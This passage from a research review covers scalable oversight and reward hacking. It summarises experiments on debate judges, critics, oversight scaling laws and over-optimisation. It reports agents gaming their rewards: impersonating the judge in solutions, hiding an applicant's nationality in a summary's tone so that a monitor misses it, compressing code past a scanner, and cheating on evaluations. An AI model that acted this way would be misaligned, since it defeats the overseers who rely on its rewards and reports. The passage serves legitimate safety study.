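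The table gives debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points (out of 100). The last two columns show how often, in a sample of transcripts, the judge worked something out for itself before giving a correct verdict.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
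| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and the small changes in the other two could be chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap on the code tasks, so extra computation does not fully explain the benefit.

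In the three successful pairings, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. For a reward, reducing wrong approvals is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the agent to produce more like it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

Debate's success depended on whether the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could from the answer alone, and on whether the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or better by only 0.7 points. When gpt-oss-20B was given a critic's objection, it mostly stopped checking and summarised the objection as if it were testimony. In every pairing, including the two where debate failed, the strong model was better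 at checking answers than at finding them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to succeed.

Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement. A judge that saw only the proposer's answer and that statement did as well as one that read the whole debate, and the two gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent critique may therefore be enough for labelling answers.

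Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more, or whether both simply reflect how capable the models are. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train an agent on the improved labels. In the successful pairings, judges with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic alone, which is a worry for amplification because the team was only about as good as its best member. That may be enough to catch many of the agent's mistakes, but only if the critic reports them.

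### Critics weaker than the agent

A critic that can't judge an answer may still help improve it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, June 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The critic could suggest, without knowing the solution, that a condition was missing or that the answer should cover a special case.

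On 60 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, Qwen3-8B solved 72% at the first attempt. It solved 75% when given critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40% itself. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 62% to 72%. On GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, critiques from the smaller model raised the larger model's score from 50.5% to 52.0%.

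The quality of the critiques mattered. Jin and colleagues selected critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse, and reused them on other attempts at the same question. They counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts was right.

| Critique | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| The weak critic's own | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Reused, helpful | 92.4% | 90.9% |
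| Reused, misleading | 83.3% | 88.0% |

Misleading critiques eliminated the gain on the science questions. On IFEval, the model still scored well above its starting point with misleading critiques, which suggests that much of the improvement there came from having a second try.

Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a good critique, and its scores rose over successive rounds. They selected the good critiques by checking whether the revised answer was correct, so the method needs known correct answers. A weak critic can only prompt the agent to use what it knows, which won't help if the agent has learned to hide that knowledge from H.

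### Assistants that share the agent's errors

Extra assistants add little if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose a critic misses 20% of faults. Three critics with independent errors would all miss only 0.8% of faults, but three copies with the same blind spots would still miss 20%. If the agent is another copy, its critics may overlook the same faults in its work that it does.

Shao and colleagues saw something like this. When a model wrote a proof and analysed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made 24% of the reward depend on the self-analysis. A model that wrote a worthless proof and admitted it could earn 0.24, while one that called the same proof perfect earned nothing.

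Another remedy is to use different models. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's view 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In panels that mixed five models and gave them different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64% but didn't improve the accuracy of the copies. Going from three judges to seven made no clear difference in either case, so variety seems to matter more than the number of judges. Mixed panels might still fail where all current models make the same error.

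### People who defer to their tools

A human may notice errors that all the models miss. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker with a search engine correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time. People with no special training in fact-checking were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% by majority vote.

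The AI was nonetheless less accurate than the people when its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% of runs agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving only these sentences to the people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

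Jain and colleagues then showed people the AI's work on the difficult sentences in nine different forms. When people saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they deferred to it, doing better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong, so on average they gained little. The best form showed only search results and quotations from web pages. It raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). With this help on the difficult sentences, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time.

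Showing people two opposing arguments side by side also prevented them from deferring to the AI, but it didn't make them more accurate. This fits poorly with the gains from debate in other experiments, though here the debate had only one turn and covered only sentences the AI was unsure about.

The quotations stopped helping as people got more practice and their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing the AI's verdicts with its reasoning and confidence now made people less accurate than when they worked alone. Developers would therefore have to keep testing whether a tool still helps the people who use it.

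### How oversight fails as the gap grows

The amplification argument requires the overseer to keep up over many cycles, while most of these experiments cover a single step. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how a whole chain would do. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an agent and gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_H and the agent's is E_A, the overseer wins with probability

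1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_H)/400))

which is 50% for equal ratings and 9% for an overseer 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues measured how a model's rating in each role rises with its general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

They then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an agent of the same general ability, and each point of general ability adds a point in either role. If the final agent is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the advantage is used up and a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chain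 succeeds 52% of the time, because there are more chances to fail. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

The estimates below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
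| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

These numbers are rough because the models were instructed to play deceptive agents and the calculation treats the steps as independent. The overseers also had no team of assistants, so a version of Amp(M) might do better. The slopes may be more informative than the percentages, since they show whether overseers or agents gain more from general ability. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the overseers gained more, as amplification requires. In Backdoor Code, the agents gained more, mainly because stronger models were more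 likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better. Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to reviewing a coding agent's patches.

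## Training against the overseer: how reward hacking starts and what slows it

Testing an overseer shows how well it judges the answers in the test, but training changes the answers. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the overseer approves 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, so its verdict is correct 92.5% of the time. But it approves 95% of wrong answers that claim another examiner has already checked them. As long as only one answer in a thousand makes this claim, the flaw lowers the overseer's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary test would probably miss it.

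An honest attempt earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475 on average, while a wrong answer with the sentence earns 0.95. Training therefore makes the sentence more common. If the agent eventually adds it to every answer and stops solving the problems, the same judge will be correct only 5% of the time.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J_true(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and J_train(π) its average reward in training. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

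J_train(π′) > J_train(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A change from π to π′ then looks like progress in training but makes the behaviour worse.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the training reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the training reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable, because no set of rooms that scores higher in training is worth less to the owner.

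This changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1 under both rewards. One that cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 in training and 1.9 with the owner. Switching to the attic alone would therefore raise its training score but lower its score with the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, among all policies that may choose at random, as language models do, two rewards are hackable unless one is constant or both rank every policy the same way.

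By this definition almost every practical reward is hackable, whether or not training finds the harmful change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore considers only training rewards that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the starting model. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy, according to the formula quoted in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). This test may be too lenient for monitoring a training run. An agent whose accuracy rises from 66% to 73% and then falls to 70% still beats its starting point, but its developers would want to know about the fall.

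### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how answer quality rises and then falls as a language model is optimised against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. They used it to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

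They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, the measure of drift used in penalties. The gold score changed by

d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and the whole gain is gone at d = 5. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising after the peak, so it gives no warning.

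Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Larger agents gained less from the optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence as those of smaller agents.

Random errors alone would not make the curve turn down. If the reward is the true value plus independent noise, and the true value and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each further point of reward brings half a point of true value on average, so the true value keeps rising. Because the curve does fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors break these assumptions or that another mechanism is at work. The invented examiner would be one such mechanism, since it raises the reward regardless of the true value.

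*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same over-optimisation curve in methods that train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the best possible gain grows roughly as

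√min(ln M, K)

Drift beyond about ln M therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more units of divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed √(ln M) closely, though for the smallest reward model a formula with ln M fitted about as well. Over that range √(ln M) grows by only 40%, so collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimise. These tests used best-of-n and a related reweighting of sampled answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual training to future work.

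### Training a critic along with the agent

A judge might be harder to exploit if it had help from a model that improves as fast as the agent does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The agent was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The tasks were competition-style maths problems, and the judge could solve about two thirds of them. The agent started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

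In the baseline, the agent reasoned privately and wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge eight times, and the reward was the share of approvals. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a critique before the judge decided. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the agent, the agent received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updated the model in both roles. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version, where those answers determined the reward.

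To see whether the judge was holding up, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, FP the number of wrong answers it approves, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a guessing judge has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves 63 of the right answers and rejects 21 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61. If it starts approving all the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 84% to 73%, but its MCC falls to 0.27.

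In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Accuracy rose at first and then declined. With the critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% |

The critic recovered this share of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers:

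(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The difference between the first two peaks is only about two percentage points, and it comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important. Developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy is highest, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train too long.

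The baseline agent had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. With a critic present, the agent didn't learn to impersonate them, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

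Some simpler changes did not help. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the agent hacked it faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Comparisons can reduce noise in a judge's verdicts without removing the errors an agent can exploit. Writing solutions in short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a faster decline. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not train alongside the agent did not improve on the baseline.

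Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, and the agent hacked it sooner. Letting the agent rebut the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level of the stronger judge with only a critique. In another test, a prompt told the agent to give wrong answers, but training overrode the prompt and the agent reached about its usual peak. This is only a mild test of misalignment, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that has just read an instruction.

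### Critics that attack the judge

The critic earns its reward by persuading the judge, so it can hack the judge too. In early experiments with no length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. The agent's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team solved this by limiting critiques, but not the critic's private reasoning, to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the critic for exceeding the limit.

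The word limit doesn't make the critic honest. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding brought no reward. It pointed out steps the agent had skipped, but also objected to ambiguities in the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the agent's first answer. But they worry that a word limit might prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

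Wells and colleagues (2026) saw the same kind of hacking in a similar experiment. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as both agent and critic on maths problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When they had two turns, they called the solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second, when the agent could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, yet the agent's accuracy kept rising.

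Both results can occur because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, it is a poor judge, but right answers still earn more on average. If the critic wins so often that both rates approach zero, this difference disappears and the agent has nothing to learn from. This may be what happened in the runs without a word limit.

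Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to the difficulty of the tasks. Wells and colleagues' agent could already solve most of its problems before training, so they had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The studies also used different models, judges and rules, and Wells and colleagues' detailed results came from a single set of runs. It is therefore too early to say which difference protected the judge in one study but not the other.

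Persuading a judge of the truth is also difficult in itself. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or rarely changed.

### Who attacks the overseer?

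Christiano expected a powerful agent to look for actions that exploit errors in its reward. As a first defence, he suggests having H inspect actions before anyone carries them out. Some attacks would remain, because H might not recognise them or because just reading them might do harm. His main hope is that H is smarter than the agent and has some access to its reasoning. H could then see which attack the agent is planning and concentrate on that one instead of defending against every possible attack.

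Wei Dai objected that the agent may have no plan to exploit H. It might be thinking about something quite unrelated to H, in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in H's evaluation, because training reinforced whatever scored well. The training process would have found the flaw, so inspecting the agent's intentions would reveal nothing wrong.

Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern and proposed inspecting earlier versions of the model as well as the current one. If an attack takes many training steps to develop, H can find the last version it can still oversee and retrain from there. If oversight works up to some point and fails from then on, H can find that point among 1,000 versions with about ten checks. H can also be unsure whether a model is acceptable, as long as it then retrains that model to be easier to inspect. Hubinger expected the more dangerous attacks to come from the model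 rather than the training process, which is much less intelligent.

Dai answered that even an unintelligent process could eventually find every flaw with enough computing power, and that future training methods might be smarter. Hubinger replied that training would still be gradual enough for H to catch an attack as it developed, but admitted that nobody yet knew what looking for attacks would involve.

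Recent experiments partly support both of them. With the weakened judge, one agent wrote "the judge is convinced" in its solution, which an overseer could recognise as an attack. Other exploits look more like Dai's case. In a counselling experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), about 60% of a model's replies came to begin with "Okay", which suggests no plan and does no harm in a single reply. These habits spread over many training steps, as Hubinger expected. But Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly, so developers can't count on a long warning.

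### Correcting the reward during training

If training keeps finding new flaws, the developers can keep repairing the reward. Baldo and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters to counsel patients and, in a second experiment, to write stories. Every five training steps, a large language model read 32 of its answers, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add one penalty to a list. A smaller model then checked every new answer against the list, and the reward became

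reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty stayed on the list until answers stopped triggering it. The table shows scores on external benchmarks, which were not part of the reward.

| Task | Reward | Best score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
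| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The same model wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which might have favoured the method, but a different grader also preferred the results with penalties.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 comparisons that taught it to reject the habits they had discovered, then restarted training. The agent hacked the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on a test set (78.5% and 78.6%), so test accuracy did not show which flaws an agent would find.

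Developers can also update the reward model continuously. *Cooper* (2025) trains it alongside the agent and reports better results than with a fixed reward model or fixed rules, though it still relies on outside language models to produce the training data. Such schemes can be unstable. According to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the performance of earlier methods collapsed after a number of batches, and adding a small positive amount to every training signal prevented this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the agent and its evaluator may also settle into a form of hacking that is harder to detect, and that a system that supplies all its own rewards still needs human preferences.

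Penalties and updates both require extra computation throughout training. Both also take effect only after a habit has appeared in the agent's answers. The method of Baldo and colleagues looks for habits that recur across several prompts, so it could miss a rare action that does great harm.

### Limiting drift and stopping early

A penalty on divergence from the starting model is easy to add and requires no knowledge of the flaws. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the agent settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training sooner would have. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. A small divergence also doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, since changing a few well-chosen words can matter a great deal.

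Stopping early adds the least overhead, but developers need some measure of true quality, at least on a sample of tasks, to know when to stop. Even with perfect timing, they would keep only the best version that a flawed reward can produce. The best counselling model without penalties scored 3.69, lower than the 3.80 that the model with penalties still had at the end of its run. The trained critic of Kenton and colleagues also gave a higher peak than the judge alone, but it slowed training because only half of each batch trained the agent to solve problems and the learning rate had to be cut to a quarter.

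### Approving single steps

Some hacks need several steps, where an early step prepares the reward for a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for these. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it. Under MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a step earns only

immediate reward + H's approval of the step

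When approving an action, H may think as far ahead as it likes, as in Christiano's proposal to score actions by their expected consequences, but it must not wait to see the actual outcome.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote the program. An AI judge rated whether the tests were correct, but not how much they covered, and the program's reward was the share of those tests it passed. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get a rating of 0.9, and the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, which gives 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for thorough tests and 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step with the judge's rating alone, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it doesn't favour trivial tests.

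The results matched this reasoning. The model with ordinary training earned more reward, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summaries to decide on the applications. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor didn't notice it. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and it decided about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

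The protection works only if the approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the model learned to signal the nationality to that copy. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as hardcoding the outputs that the tests expect. An agent that can only learn plans H approves of will miss good plans that H can't understand, which is Christiano's problem of competitiveness again. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and advise closer monitoring for now.

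### Signs to watch during a run

The clearest sign of hacking is that the reward keeps rising while an independent measure of quality levels off or falls. Developers therefore need some tasks with known answers, or a stronger judge that takes no part in training. Measuring the reward on new problems is not enough. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a judge's rewards carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards for correct answers did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every problem, while each problem takes different skills to solve. Hacking began sooner when they used only a fifth of the training data.

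On tasks with known answers, developers can track how many wrong answers the judge approves and how many right ones it rejects. A rise in wrong approvals suggests that the agent is fooling the judge, while a rise in wrong rejections suggests that the critic is. If there is a critic, developers can also track how long its critiques are, how often it wins and whether it ever concedes. They can monitor the judge's verdicts too. In the baseline of Kenton and colleagues, these shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the judge checked less and repeated more of the agent's argument.

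Repetition can reveal hacking even when no correct answers are known. In the story-writing run without penalties, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The agent's private reasoning changed too, although the reward model never scored it. The share that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Developers can regularly count common openings, phrases and themes, and read the answers in which they are spreading.

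Some of these signs stop being useful if they become part of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that loses reward when a scanner flags malicious code, and then learns to compress the code so that the scanner no longer detects it. Developers who penalise one sign therefore need to keep others that training never uses.

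## Testing whether high reward produced good behaviour

Developers can fix every error they find in a reward and still not know what the agent has learned. Suppose a coding agent was scored correctly in every training episode, so it earned reward only for honest repairs. It may now repair bugs because users ask it to, or because it expects a grader (whatever computes its score) to check the result. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second motive reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The agent may instead have learned something cruder, such as getting rid of error messages.

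| What the agent is after | In training | Where the check misses something the user wants | Where nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the user asked | Repairs the bug | Repairs the bug | Repairs the bug |
| Scoring well with the grader | Repairs the bug | Satisfies the check | Training does not settle this |
| Getting rid of error messages | Repairs the bug | May just hide the message | May just hide the message |

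Training can't separate these agents because it acts only on their scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation that makes this easy to see. Let p be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and let L = ln(p / (1 − p)) be its log-odds. If the behaviour scores g standard deviations above the alternatives, then

rate of change of L = κη × g

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With κη = 0.01 per step and g steady at 0.5, a behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts reaches 50% after about 920 steps. With g = 0 it stays at 1%. After fitting the constant to a single run, the Beam developers predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Using only measurements from before reinforcement learning, they also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. But two motives that always lead to the same scores have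 g = 0 relative to each other, so which one the agent ends up with depends on where it started and on how easily it learns each.

### Does reward become the agent's goal?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that nothing in reinforcement learning makes reward the agent's goal by definition. Training strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded action. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was probably attending to the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and bin it. Training can strengthen the thought "this will earn me reward" only if the robot already has that thought and acts on it. If the robot later discovers that a button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press it.

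Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, agents that head for red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for spreading their genes but did not produce animals that aim to do so.

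Turner has since given up one supporting argument, that an agent can't think about reward early in training because it doesn't yet know what reward is. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner still distinguishes wanting reward for its own sake from finding an unintended solution, such as hardcoding a test's expected outputs, and thinks nearly all the cheating observed so far is the second kind. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

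Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition. For them, an agent seeks reward to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. An agent can fit this definition without tampering with its reward function, so Turner's evidence does not rule out such an agent.

If reward doesn't determine the agent's goal, somebody has to find out which rewards lead to which goals. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that hardly anyone is doing so. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, he writes, will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. In his main example, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward can depend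 only on lies that the overseer detects. The first description makes the penalty sound like a good idea, while the second makes it sound like a bad one.

In the companion post *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes expects an agent trained this way to learn the second lesson. Whenever it breaks a rule undetected and gains by it, training strengthens the habit, which can start with small, deniable cases and spread to serious ones. The argument applies to every reward that depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, which includes almost all rewards in use.

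An agent's learned values can also overrule its reward, in Byrnes's terms. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they expect to enjoy it too much, and some alcoholics take a medicine to change how they respond to drink. A person may welcome this, but the designer of the reward would find it hard to predict what such an agent will do.

Byrnes thinks that the human brain's rewards respond partly to thoughts. For example, people feel proud when they imagine a friend's approval, and this may be why many of them behave decently when nobody is looking. He hopes that designers can learn from this, but he has not finished designing such a reward himself. He is mainly concerned with a future kind of AI that works more like a brain. He applies the argument to language models only if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning instead of on the text they first learned from.

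### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Designers usually deal with a wrong motive by making training more varied. If some mazes have the red object away from the goal, agents that head for red objects lose reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work against reward-seeking, because an agent that works out what each grader rewards will score well in the new mazes too.

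More varied training may even encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework which predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. For example, if 10,000 training episodes are spread over 10 kinds of task, the agent gets 1,000 chances to learn the tricks of each, but if they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10. In both cases, all 10,000 episodes let the agent practise the general habit of asking what the grader will check, provided that what it learns in one task carries over to the next.

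An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, presents a toy model of this process. The model divides the agent's attempts by whether the agent reasons about reward. Each kind of attempt has a starting skill level, a rate of improvement and a degree to which improvement carries over between environments. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win out if it starts at a higher skill level and the alternative doesn't improve too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to catch up. With more environments, skills that carry over well improve faster. In the simulations, even an agent that rarely reasoned about reward at the start ended up doing so most of the time, if training was varied enough.

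Among other simplifications, the model assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. It also doesn't account for the extra reasoning such an agent must do, which a commenter thought could change the result. The post proposes testing these assumptions on small models whose skills experimenters can set. It acknowledges that a reward-seeker may behave well outside training, for instance if it considers what a good grader would reward. Still, the argument is a reason to look for reward-seeking in the broad training that developers use to make agents generally capable.

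### Tasks that tempt the agent to cheat

The most direct test is to give a trained agent a task with a loophole and count how often the agent uses it. The security startup Gray Swan did this for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tests covered 25 scenarios, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

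| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences this large show that cheating is not an unavoidable result of training on rewards. Even so, the lowest rate may be too high. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, recommends aiming for a rate very close to 0%, because agents meet such chances many times a day. If an agent met 100 of them a day and cheated on 0.8%, independently each time, it would cheat at least once on 55% of days. At 4.1%, it would cheat on more than 98% of days. (Ordinary work may be less tempting than scenarios designed to tempt.)

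Models also cheat when nobody is trying to provoke it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, which measure what models can do. A model that cheats in such a test can appear to have an ability it lacks.

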